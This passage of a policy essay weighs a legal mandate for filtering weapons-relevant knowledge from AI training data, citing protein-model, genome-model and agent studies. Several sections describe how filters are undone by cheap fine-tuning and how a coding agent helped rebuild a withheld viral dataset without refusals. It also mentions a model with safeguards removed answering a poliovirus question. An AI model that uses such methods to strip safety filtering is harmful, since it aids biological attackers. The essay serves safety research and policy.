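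It's also hard to say why the effect faded. Websites may have found ways to comply without dropping small suppliers, or noticed that nobody was enforcing the law. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and 21 of 30 national authorities said they didn't have enough staff, money and technical resources. If weak enforcement was the reason, a strictly enforced filtering mandate could have a more lasting effect on competition than the GDPR did. The use of suppliers had also been growing for years, which could have hidden a lasting effect. Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group because the GDPR reaches so many sites, so they trust their short-run figures more. They didn't observe prices, so the study doesn't show that anyone paid more.

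A few firms dominated the market for the most capable AI models before anyone proposed a filtering mandate, and the price of chips probably keeps out far more firms than the mandate would.

### Exempting smaller developers

The main reply to the cost objection is to exempt smaller developers. The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Its proposed duties, such as testing for catastrophic risks, don't include filtering, but a filtering mandate could use the same thresholds.

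An exemption like this works well for limiting costs. The hypothetical fixed cost of $5 million would be at most 1 percent of revenue for a company that earns at least $500 million, and a typical firm with a $20 million training budget would pay nothing. The spending test is a sensible addition because some AI companies spend heavily before they earn much. But a start-up with little revenue could still spend $900 million a year on research and remain exempt.

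California's law on frontier models already uses a similar combination. According to the National Law Review, it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual gross revenues above $500 million. The state's technology department must review the definitions every year.

The weak point of both schemes is that they depend on the number of operations used to train a model. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. A filtering duty that applied to each model above California's threshold would therefore have missed most of the models that a leading company released that year.

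*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for plans that rely on monitoring computing power. The post quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, and reports a later clarification that the figure includes the training that follows pretraining. A commenter pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

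The disclosure is a weaker objection to Anthropic's own proposed threshold, which is ten times lower, because a model can use considerably less than 10^26 operations and still use more than 10^25. But as training methods improve, increasingly capable models will fall below that threshold too. If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need fewer than 10^25 in a little over two years. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

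A threshold based on a model's test results would suit a law about testing better than a law about filtering, because a developer has to filter the data before it trains the model, when there is nothing to test. The main advantage of a compute threshold is that the developer already knows roughly how much computation it plans to use.

It could try to forecast the model's abilities instead. Kaplan says that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is useful for forecasting how strong it will be after pretraining. But later training can add a lot. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, compared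 with 149 for o3. A forecast made before pretraining could therefore put a model on the wrong side of the law's threshold.

A filtering mandate should probably depend more on company size than on the size of the training run. Revenue and spending are known in advance, and they don't fall when someone invents a more efficient algorithm. A law could also cover every new model from a company that has ever trained one above the compute threshold. Both rules would cover Anthropic's cheaper models but not a small company that learned to train an equally capable model.

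### The dispute over open-weight models

In July 2026, the American AI industry argued publicly about whether safety rules protect large companies from competition. The dispute concerned restrictions on open-weight models and safety testing, not a filtering mandate, but opponents of a mandate would surely make the same accusation.

After the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, the Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories. It accused them of stealing American research by training their models on the outputs of American ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes the industry's alarm at the prospect of restrictions on open models.

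Microsoft organised an open letter, dated 24 July, defending open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon. The letter argues that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure. OpenAI and Google signed late, and Anthropic didn't sign.

Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. The general charge is regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones.

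Dario Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He granted that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition, but said this had never been his goal. He added that such a ban would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also welcomed industry proposals for mandatory testing that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

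The law firm Mishcon de Reya thought this was the right structure. But its *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) also says that a wealthy laboratory can comply with the proposed rules more easily than a small open-source team, and that AI companies shouldn't set the thresholds alone. Both points seem fair. Anthropic's thresholds do cover Anthropic, but a rival just above them would face the same fixed costs with much less money.

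The charge of regulatory capture may be weaker against a filtering mandate than against a general duty to keep risk low. A company with a closed model can meet the general duty by monitoring its users, which an open-weight developer can't do. A clear filtering rule could let such a developer show that it had taken precautions, though this would help only if the regulator then allowed it to release the model.

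### Foreign developers

A national law can't easily compel a foreign company to filter its data, and the best open-weight models come from abroad. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models available to the public. He counted from the date a closed model first matched its score on an index of general ability. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in early November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

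Even if Congress passed a filtering mandate, every American company obeyed it, and the filters worked perfectly, someone who wanted an unfiltered model might still be able to download one about three months behind the frontier. Filtering Ergo would achieve particularly little, because an attacker could already get a stronger model from Moonshot.

That conclusion is uncertain. The index covers general ability, so the gap in biology could be larger or smaller, and Raschka's comparison doesn't show whether Moonshot's training data includes hazardous material. But attackers seem to have several models to choose from. The top five were almost level on the pathogen test that Reflection reported, so removing the knowledge from any one of them would have left four others about as good.

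The law could also push legitimate users towards foreign models. A vaccine researcher who found an American model weak in virology could switch to an unfiltered Chinese one, and the American company would lose a customer without making anyone safer. American start-ups and established companies already use Chinese open models widely.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the fullest reply to the problem of foreign models, though it defends safety reviews in general rather than filtering. MacCarthy would make compliance with American safety rules a condition of access to the American market. If a model failed its review, the government could order sites such as Hugging Face not to host it and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft not to run it. Some people would still get the weights, but he points out that governments ban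 guns and child pornography even though criminals evade those bans.

This would be a real obstacle for many attackers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so most people would have to rent computers to run it. Smaller models are harder to control because users can run them at home. Mishcon de Reya adds that restricting weights does very little against anyone who can train or steal a model.

The GDPR study gives some reason to think that a country can influence foreign companies that want access to its market. The law applies to foreign websites that serve people in the EU, and sites with a small share of EU visitors cut more suppliers than sites with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is because the maximum fine depends on a company's global revenue, so a firm with little European business can still face a large penalty. A filtering mandate could use the same formula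 against a foreign company that sells access to its models in the United States, but it would have little effect on one that gives its weights away and earns nothing there.

A regulator would also struggle to check whether a foreign company had complied. It could demand records from Moonshot as a condition of market access, but it couldn't enter the company's offices in China and question the engineers separately. It could test the published weights, which is another reason rules about a model's abilities are easier to enforce abroad than rules about its training data.

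MacCarthy and Amodei both conclude that the lasting answer is cooperation with China. Amodei says testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because China would benefit too. MacCarthy argues that the United States would have more bargaining power if it applied its rules to all models first. The US government's voluntary review programme apparently leaves out open-weight models, and MacCarthy thinks this gives up an incentive for China to cooperate.

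China is in some ways better placed than the United States to require filtering, because it could add weapons knowledge to the list of risks in its existing standards for training data. At least one Chinese developer, Moonshot, has also reduced a dangerous ability without an American law requiring it. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company measured how well Kimi K3.1 Pro could write working cyberattacks and weakened that ability before publishing the weights. This is the company's own account and it concerns hacking rather than biology, but it suggests that foreign developers won't always ignore a risk that nobody can force them to address.

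### Released models and exempt firms

A filtering mandate also can't remove anything from models that are already public. MacCarthy describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model answered, though the demonstration doesn't establish that the answer would have worked.

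The usual response is that old models matter less as new ones overtake them. Filtering the training data of future models could still keep them from giving dangerous help that today's models are too weak to give. The benefit depends on how dangerous existing models already are, which a legislature would want to know before imposing compliance costs.

Old models can also stay competitive for longer than expected. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base model as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so Moonshot produced a considerably better model without new pretraining. A duty that applied only to new pretraining runs wouldn't have covered K3.1 Pro. Developers with an unfiltered base model could keep improving it for some time, and a strict mandate would give them a reason to. A legislature could close this gap by setting a date after which companies couldn't release new versions of unfiltered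 models. That would amount to ordering them to retrain, which is the most expensive item in the table of costs.

The exemption for small developers leaves another gap. MacCarthy describes Reflection as a start-up. If the company earns and spends less than Anthropic's thresholds, a mandate that used them would exempt it, even though its Beam model came first on the pathogen test.

Specialised biological models would escape the law even more easily because they are small. By the usual rule of thumb, a model the size of the largest protein models in the British filtering experiment would reach 10^25 operations only after training on more than 500 trillion tokens. A compute threshold designed for chatbots therefore exempts the models that biosecurity researchers such as Pannu worry about most.

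Legislators could set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, but many of the developers covered would be universities and small companies. Fixed costs burden these developers most, so the government would have to provide a shared classifier, or something like it, before requiring them to filter their data.

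## Knowledge that models infer, look up or are taught later

Even if a mandate bound every developer in the world, it would govern only what a model learns in pretraining. Critics say a model can also gain hazardous knowledge by inferring what the filter removed, looking it up, or learning it in later training. The evidence for this is strong for some models and sources but surprisingly limited for others.

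### Inferring what the filter removed

Out-of-context reasoning means combining facts from the training data that are not in the prompt, or context. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the term to Berglund and colleagues, who in 2023 fine-tuned a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot named Pangolin that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the prompt did not mention German.

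Treutlein and colleagues point out in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) that if a developer filters a dangerous fact out of the training data, hints about it may remain scattered across other documents, and a model might piece them together. In one of their five tasks, they fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known ones. The model could then say that the city was Paris, and answer other questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. This kind of inference was unreliable in other cases, especially when smaller models had to learn complicated structures.

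The Paris result is limited evidence against filtering, because the model had already been trained on a lot of text about Paris and only had to infer which familiar city fitted the numbers. A filter is meant to remove the equivalent of that text. The experiment is stronger evidence of a problem when the hazard is a connection between two facts that each appear in ordinary textbooks. Removing the papers that state the connection may achieve little if a model can infer it without them.

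Other results from the same period were mixed. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) reached the conclusion in its title, and noted that the same reasoning is easy when the facts are in the prompt. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that GPT-4o could use facts it had learned about fictional chatbots to infer which of them had produced a sample of text. It could do so only for some behaviours, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of the ability. Both models are now old, so a legislator can't learn much about current ones from their failures.

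Casper and colleagues still list as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge, in practical settings, from harmless data that a filter has approved. The obvious test is to train a frontier reasoning model on filtered data and see whether it can reconstruct what the filter removed. Nobody seems to have published this test, which would cost as much as a frontier model.

### Principles and measurements

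AI can now produce knowledge that wasn't in its training data. Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, lists some of the mathematics that AI produced in autumn 2026, including a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, neither of which was in any training corpus. It therefore no longer works to argue, as the newsletter Hyperdimensional did in early 2024, that a language model trained on the internet shouldn't be expected to produce new scientific insights.

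But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a proof follows from its premises and a computer can check it without an experiment. Much of the information a weapons filter is meant to remove comes from experiments on particular materials or organisms. Reasoning can narrow down the possible results, but it often can't settle which is right. The German physicists who rejected graphite, for instance, had the theory but not a correct measurement.

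*Hyperdimensional*'s other argument, that knowledge differs from know-how, has held up better. *Hyperdimensional* pointed out that even after predicting a protein's structure, biologists still had to do experiments to find out what the protein does in a cell.

A more formal version of this point comes from *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), a theoretical paper. It starts from the Good–Turing estimate, an old statistical method for judging how much a sample has missed:

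chance that the next fact is new ≈ facts seen exactly once ÷ all observations

If a reader has noted 1,000 facts, counting repeats, and 50 of them came up only once, the chance that the next one will be new is about 5 percent. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. Earlier work used it to explain why language models make things up. The 2026 paper argues that discoveries must come from the missing mass too, since by definition they aren't in the training data. According to the paper, discoveries lie on a fairly small frontier of plausible conjectures, where true ones are mixed with hallucinations, and beyond that frontier there is a vast number of falsehoods.

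If that is right, a model guessing at a laboratory detail that the filter removed would also produce wrong guesses that look as good as the correct ones. Having to test the guesses would slow an attacker down but not necessarily stop one who has a laboratory and plenty of time.

### Models that stop at 1930

Models trained only on old text are the nearest thing to a direct experiment. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. A cutoff date is a kind of filter, so the model must have either inferred anything it gets right about later decades or picked it up by accident.

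The researchers measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, most noticeably for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) found much the same pattern with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Its researchers treat a correct answer about an event after the cutoff as a sign that modern text has leaked into the training data, so they evidently don't expect a model to work out particular events.

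The model from 1930 did better with principles. Levine and colleagues gave it problems in Python, a programming language that didn't exist until about 1990, along with a few example programs. With 100 attempts at each problem, it solved some. In one case, it was given a program that encoded a message by shifting every letter five places, and it wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct answers were either one-line programs or small changes to the examples. It did far worse than a model of the same design trained on the modern web, though models trained on old text have been improving slowly as they get larger.

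So these models could sometimes extend a principle but were poor at supplying specifics. This fits the distinction between deduction and measurement, but the models are weak: none is a reasoning model, and scanning errors had garbled much of the old text they were trained on. The cutoff also removes far more than any law would. A model trained without documents on hazardous virology would still have the rest of modern biology, which should make inference easier.

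The leaks may matter more to a regulator than the inferences. Levine and colleagues ran a classifier over the corpus to remove documents that didn't belong in 1930. An earlier version of the model still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion-parameter version contains some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. This is clearly leakage, because no one could have deduced the United Nations. Leakage would be harder to identify in virology. If a filtered model answered a hazardous question, the developer could say that the model had inferred the answer, which would be a defence under a duty to filter. Missing a paper might violate that duty, but an inspector might have no way to show that the filter had missed one.

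Researchers are trying to design better tests. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, remove the technical terms from established scientific ideas and ask models to find the solution again. But the models may well have read the solution during training, so success doesn't prove that they could have found it on their own. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose that a committee choose a historical breakthrough and that the AI system get only what people knew before it. They concede that such a dataset would be hard to prepare. A version that tested a filtered subject, using a harmless topic in place of the hazardous one, would be the most useful experiment on this part of the objection.

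### Looking it up

A model doesn't have to infer information that is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt included the relevant abstract. An attacker could paste a paper into the prompt, just as a vaccine team could.

The user of an ordinary chatbot still has to know which paper to look for, find it and recognise that it is the right one, all steps she might have wanted the model's help with. An agent can do this work for her. An agent is a model set up to carry out a long task by itself, using tools such as a search engine or a programming environment. It can run dozens of searches, read the results and search again for whatever is missing. The more a model works this way, the less its abilities depend on knowledge from pretraining.

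Filtering is especially vulnerable to models looking up what they weren't trained on, because much of the material a filter removes is still on the public web. The mandate would bar the developer from training on a page but leave the page online for the developer's agent to read.

A filtered agent could still be less dangerous than an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues gave the model the right abstract, so they tested whether it could use a document but not whether it could find one. People who know nothing about a field tend to search it badly, and the same may be true of models. No published study seems to compare filtered and unfiltered agents on a long task with search tools.

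How much a filter hinders an agent that can look facts up may depend on small differences in how reliably it finds them. Suppose a task requires 20 facts, an agent trained on filtered data has to look up every one, and a single failure ruins the task. If the agent finds the right answer 90 percent of the time, it gets all 20 with a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. If it finds the right answer 99 percent of the time, that probability rises to about 82 percent. These numbers are invented, and a real agent could notice and correct some of its mistakes. Still, the same filter might hinder today's agent considerably and next year's hardly at all.

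A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict the model's tools, for example by blocking certain sites or by running the classifier it built to filter its corpus on every page the agent retrieves. Casper and colleagues note that such a company can also verify who its customers are and watch for misuse. A critic will answer that these controls leave little need to filter the corpus, because a company that can stop its agent from using a hazardous page can presumably also stop it from repeating one it has memorised.

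That goes a bit too far, because safeguards fail. A user who tricks a filtered model into answering gets less from it than from an unfiltered one, unless he can also bypass the restrictions on search. Still, for a hosted model the filter is a backup to those safeguards.

Nobody can restrict the search tools used with an open-weight model, because the user supplies them. Casper and colleagues describe external safeguards as trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. The reply about restricting tools therefore applies only to closed models, which need filtering least.

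### What the protein experiment did

Researchers have studied further training most closely in biological models. The fullest study is *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, which Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford University and elsewhere published in October 2026. Its headline result is that undoing a filter cost about $80 at most, but some of its other results favor filtering.

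A protein is a chain of amino acids. A protein language model learns from millions of these chains by predicting amino acids that its developers have hidden. The researchers trained their own models using the design of ESM-2, a popular open-weight family, at five sizes: 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. They drew on nearly 50 million protein sequences and prepared four filtered datasets, with each broader filter also removing everything the narrower ones did.

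| Tier | What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins, plus similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

The team used two narrower filters, one for pathogens on official control lists and one for influenza A, only for testing. The largest model was too expensive to train on every dataset, so the team trained it on the unfiltered data and on the data left by the two broadest filters.

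The researchers then tested how well the models could predict hidden amino acids, which mutations damage a protein, and which distant parts of a folded protein touch each other. Filtering made models of every size worse at predicting hidden amino acids in viral proteins. It had a clear effect on mutation predictions only at the two largest sizes. The mutation score is the correlation between the model's ranking of mutations and laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the largest model's average score on 31 viral tests by 0.124.

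Performance on non-viral proteins stayed almost the same. At the largest size, contact prediction improved by 0.6 percentage points for non-viral proteins and fell by 2.8 points for viral ones.

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. It should have shrunk if bigger models were better at inferring what viral proteins look like from the rest of their data. When scaled from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral mutations (with a margin of error from 13 to 60 percent), but 99 percent as much on non-viral ones.

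Filtering mainly hurt the models' performance on one family, the Retroviridae, which includes HIV. Among families with enough test sequences to judge, it accounted for about 77.5 percent of the decline in the largest model's ability to predict hidden amino acids. It was also the only family where the researchers could be confident that performance on mutations had declined at all. Performance on the family that contains influenza barely changed. This is probably because the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses and so had the most to lose there. A regulator relying on an average score could therefore conclude that a filter works even if it barely reduces a model's ability with a virus that worries people more.

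Narrow filters did better here than the evidence from language models would suggest. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest, but raised the loss on viral proteins by only about 1.6 times as much. The organism labels in genetic databases may help explain the difference.

### What it cost to undo

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed viral proteins. They counted a model as recovered when its average score matched that of an unfiltered model of the same size.

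Every model recovered, and the most expensive case, predicting hidden amino acids at 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. The models recovered their average score on mutations for less than that, though a few individual tests still fell somewhat short. At 650 million parameters, recovery on the officially listed pathogens took less than half as much computing as on the slowest group of viruses, so the barrier was lower for the viruses that mattered more. Recovery also made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but that would matter little to an attacker.

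Computing costs don't explain why filtering was easier to undo in protein models than in language models. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien's fine-tuning attacks on a filtered language model cost only about $50, about as much as the attacks on protein models. The language model still knew less afterwards than an unfiltered one had at the start, whereas the attacks on protein models restored their average scores. An attacker on a protein model can download the exact data the filter removed, already labelled, for free. Nobody has published an equivalent dataset of weapons knowledge in prose.

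The study has several limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They tested one family of models and trained each version only once, so chance could account for some of the differences between model sizes. They also trained for less than a third as long as ESM-2's developers did, and the filter's effect was still growing when they stopped. ESM-2 is weak on viruses compared with other protein models. All three tasks are proxies, and no benchmark yet connects a change in these scores to the ability to cause harm. The price given for the attack covers only computing and leaves out the work of finding and preparing the data, which is reasonable for public sequences but not for data that is kept private. The price could also be too high, because the researchers tried only one kind of attack and cheaper ones may exist. Some protein models look up related sequences while making a prediction,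 and filtering may work less well on those.

### The Evo 2 experiments

The developers of Evo 2, a genome model that people actually use, had already filtered its training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on the genomes of 110 harmful viruses that infect humans and kept 12 others aside for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect only bacteria.

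The recovery was partial. Median perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better, fell from 3.83 to 3.55 on the 12 unseen viruses. But the control copy reached 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned copies wasn't statistically significant.

They also tested whether the models could identify which mutations in the SARS-CoV-2 spike protein help the virus evade antibodies, although none had been trained on data from that virus. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The original model and the control did no better than guessing. The copy trained on human viruses scored 0.59, and EVEscape, a tool built for this task, scores 0.8.

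On these numbers, an attacker would do better to use the specialist tool. Black and colleagues may have understated what is possible, because they had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could process at once. They also tested only prediction, not the design of new sequences. They add that attackers can tolerate failure better than doctors can, because an attacker loses less when a design doesn't work than a doctor does when a vaccine doesn't. Maiwald and colleagues note that no unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so nobody knows how much of the lost ability came back.

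*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a follow-up by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes how Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, repeated part of the experiment over a weekend in March 2026 using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The work cost about $760. Black, a specialist, had needed several weeks. The original team had deliberately withheld its dataset, but the agent built a similar one from public sources. Lukosiute encountered no refusals or questions about the purpose of the work.

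The fine-tuned model improved a lot on the viruses it trained on, but its improvement on 12 unseen ones (from 3.60 to 3.09) again wasn't statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with Black's several weeks isn't quite fair, because Lukosiute and the agent could use training code that other scientists had since published. There was also no control group, and an AI engineer isn't an ordinary member of the public. Righetti and colleagues think the risk from Evo 2 is probably low even after fine-tuning, because better models for harmful purposes are already public.

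### Raising the cost and guarding the data

Supporters of filtering can reply that undoing it takes more compute in larger models. In the protein study, recovery on hidden amino acids took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations) at 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million, and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need less data to catch up. The larger models did learn faster, but not by enough to make up for the larger gap they had to close.

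They say the cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. A crude extrapolation from their figures gives between $5,000 and $30,000 for a model a hundred times the size of their largest. That would deter a lone amateur but not a government, a company or a reasonably funded terrorist group, and biological models are mostly small anyway. The reply is better suited to large language models, which are already expensive to run and for which the attacker also has to find the data.

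When the team removed only some virus families from the training set of the 650-million-parameter model, the model got worse at those families and stayed about as good at the rest. It couldn't make up for the missing families by learning from the ones that remained. If models need data on a particular family to become good at it, keeping that data out of circulation should work better than asking developers not to train on it.

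Fine-tuning on data that nobody would think of restricting recovered part of what a filter had removed. The researchers took the largest model trained without viral proteins or their close relatives and fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of mutations in *non-viral* proteins, which the filter had allowed. This closed 63 percent of its original gap to the unfiltered model on held-out viral tests, and 33 percent on a separate set of viral tests. An unfiltered model that received the same training stayed well ahead, so the filter still had an effect.

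Righetti and colleagues support data controls because producing training data can cost far more than training a model on it. They estimate that training AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, cost around $1 million in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 today. The data it learned from took decades of laboratory work worth about $12 billion. Algorithms and chips are getting cheaper, and coding agents are reducing engineering costs, but obtaining new experimental data still requires laboratory work.

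This argument holds only for threats that depend on new data, which the Biosecurity Data Levels are meant to control. It also supports a different law, one that would place the duty on the scientists and database operators who hold the data. A filtering mandate would add protection only if developers obtained restricted data legitimately and then trained on it.

### Whom a partial barrier stops

Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. In their view, practical defences can at most make tampering sufficiently onerous. Like locks and passwords, such defences can still be useful, because most people who might misuse a model have limited skill, money and patience.

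A partial barrier is most useful against someone who would ask a chatbot a dangerous question on impulse, or download an open model and ask it instead. That person probably won't build a dataset and fine-tune a model. If they have no search tool, or don't know what to look for, a filtered language model may leave them without an answer. The barrier is much less useful against someone who already knows the literature, and almost useless against an expert who has a protein model, $80 and a public database.

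Unskilled users face other obstacles too, so the filter's effect is hard to isolate. Nearly all the novices who used Beam in Reflection's small trial scored zero, presumably for reasons that filtering wouldn't have changed. A filter would matter for the few who could overcome the other obstacles.

Coding agents weaken the argument from partial barriers because they supply the missing skill. In Lukosiute's weekend project, for example, her own experience surely helped, but the agent found and processed the viral data, which were the parts she knew least about. Righetti and colleagues also suggest that agents could compile new datasets from results scattered through the appendices of published articles. That would weaken the main reason for thinking that filtering protects language models better than protein models, which is that the data is hard to collect.

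A company that hosts a coding agent could train it to refuse to help undo a filter, and Righetti and colleagues urge developers to test for this. For now, how long a filter in one company's open-weight model withstands an unskilled attacker depends partly on whether another company's agent will help to undo it. Refusals by hosted agents would delay attackers for a while, but open-weight agents are only months behind hosted ones, and their users can remove the refusals.

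## Ways to write the duty and the trade-offs between them

Most of the objections assume a statute under which the government lists hazardous material and developers have to remove it. Legislators could write the duty in other ways, some of which wouldn't require filtering. The table compares five designs.

| Design | What a developer must do | What a regulator checks | Objections it mostly answers | Objections it leaves standing |
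|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed removal | Remove everything on an official list before pretraining | The filter, the corpus and the training logs | Vague wording | Lost science, outdated methods, secret data, later fine-tuning |
| Filter or explain | Filter, or justify a different safeguard | The filter or the justification | Outdated methods | Paperwork, disputes over what counts as an equal safeguard |
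| Disclosure | Report whether and how it filtered | Whether the report is complete and true | Official definitions, most of the cost, most of the censorship worry | A company may do nothing |
| Capability tests | Test the finished model and keep the risk acceptable by any method | The results and how testers obtained them | Defining the data, outdated methods, inference from harmless data | Abilities the tests miss, discovery after the money is spent |
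| Control at source | Get approval to use restricted data and train where its holder stores it | Classifications, approvals and access logs | Fine-tuning on new hazardous data | Old public data, defining the data, foreign databases |

### A fixed list, or a duty to filter or explain

Fixed removal is the simplest form of filtering mandate. The "Catastrophe Avoidance" set from Marshall and colleagues is probably the closest thing to a ready-made list, and a developer could apply it with a filter like the one O'Brien and colleagues built. The list would be harder to extend to hacking. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear whether filtering can limit an ability closely tied to a useful one, as offensive hacking is to cyber defence.

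A developer could also remove everything on the list and still publish a dangerous model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that excluding viral data from a genome model wasn't a robust safeguard by itself, because some of the capability remained or could be regained.

Under a duty to filter or explain, filtering would be the default, and a developer that preferred another safeguard would have to justify it. Parts of the EU's rules already work like this. A company that doesn't sign the Code of Practice, such as Meta, has to explain how its own measures satisfy the AI Act. It can do this by comparing them with the Code's measures, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff. It may also get more questions from the AI Office. Companies that do sign can still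 depart from many of the listed cybersecurity measures if they adopt alternatives that achieve the same objectives and justify them in a report to the Office, according to the Code's text on the Future of Life Institute site.

The Code treats filtering as only one example of a mitigation, not as the default. If a statute made filtering the default but let developers justify an alternative, a developer could use Anthropic's removable modules instead, which a fixed requirement to remove data wouldn't allow. A duty to filter or explain would therefore answer most of the objection that a law would lock in today's technique.

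If the law allows alternatives that are "as good as filtering", it is hard to decide which filter they must match. The standard could be the Deep Ignorance filter or the one OpenAI found ineffective for gpt-oss. A regulator would need a common measure of protection, which in practice means testing models.

European regulators don't have a common measure yet. In October 2026, the research organisation GovAI reported in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* that the EU's rules leave developers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate biological risks, document them and report them to the AI Office. Methods, baselines and formats differ, so one company's results are hard to compare with another's. Evaluations have also focused on ordinary public releases and covered special access for trusted users less consistently. Outsiders can see little of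 what companies do about worrying findings.

GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five areas:

- evaluating the risks of trusted-access programmes
- monitoring models after release, with a process for escalating and reporting incidents
- reporting how well safeguards resist biological misuse
- linking each capability threshold to a named response
- reporting in a standard format how much a model would help someone with biological work, known as its uplift

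Linking thresholds to specific responses would be especially useful in a filter-or-explain law. A developer could commit in writing to keep a model's weights private and filter the next model's training data if the model scores above a set level on a virology test. A regulator could check whether the developer kept that commitment without ruling on individual documents. But filtering would start only after a model had already crossed the threshold.

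### Disclosure

Disclosure is probably the quickest duty to put into law. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) analysed a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June and judged its transparency requirements the most ready to implement, because companies' existing reports could serve as templates.

When companies choose what to disclose, the results are uneven. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the language of model cards clusters by developer, regardless of the model's popularity, and argues for a compulsory baseline for every vendor. It also criticises model cards for leaving out whether a model learned from another model's output. That omission matters for filtering because a developer could carefully filter virology out of its web text and then train on answers written by an unfiltered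 model, which might put some of it back. A disclosure form should cover both data filtering and training on other models' output.

Redactions are a harder problem. Khan points out that under OpenAI's proposal, a company would write its own report and decide what to withhold from it, and the annual audit wouldn't test whether the report was complete. Khan suggests filing an unredacted version with a regulator and appointing someone to settle disputes over what the public may see.

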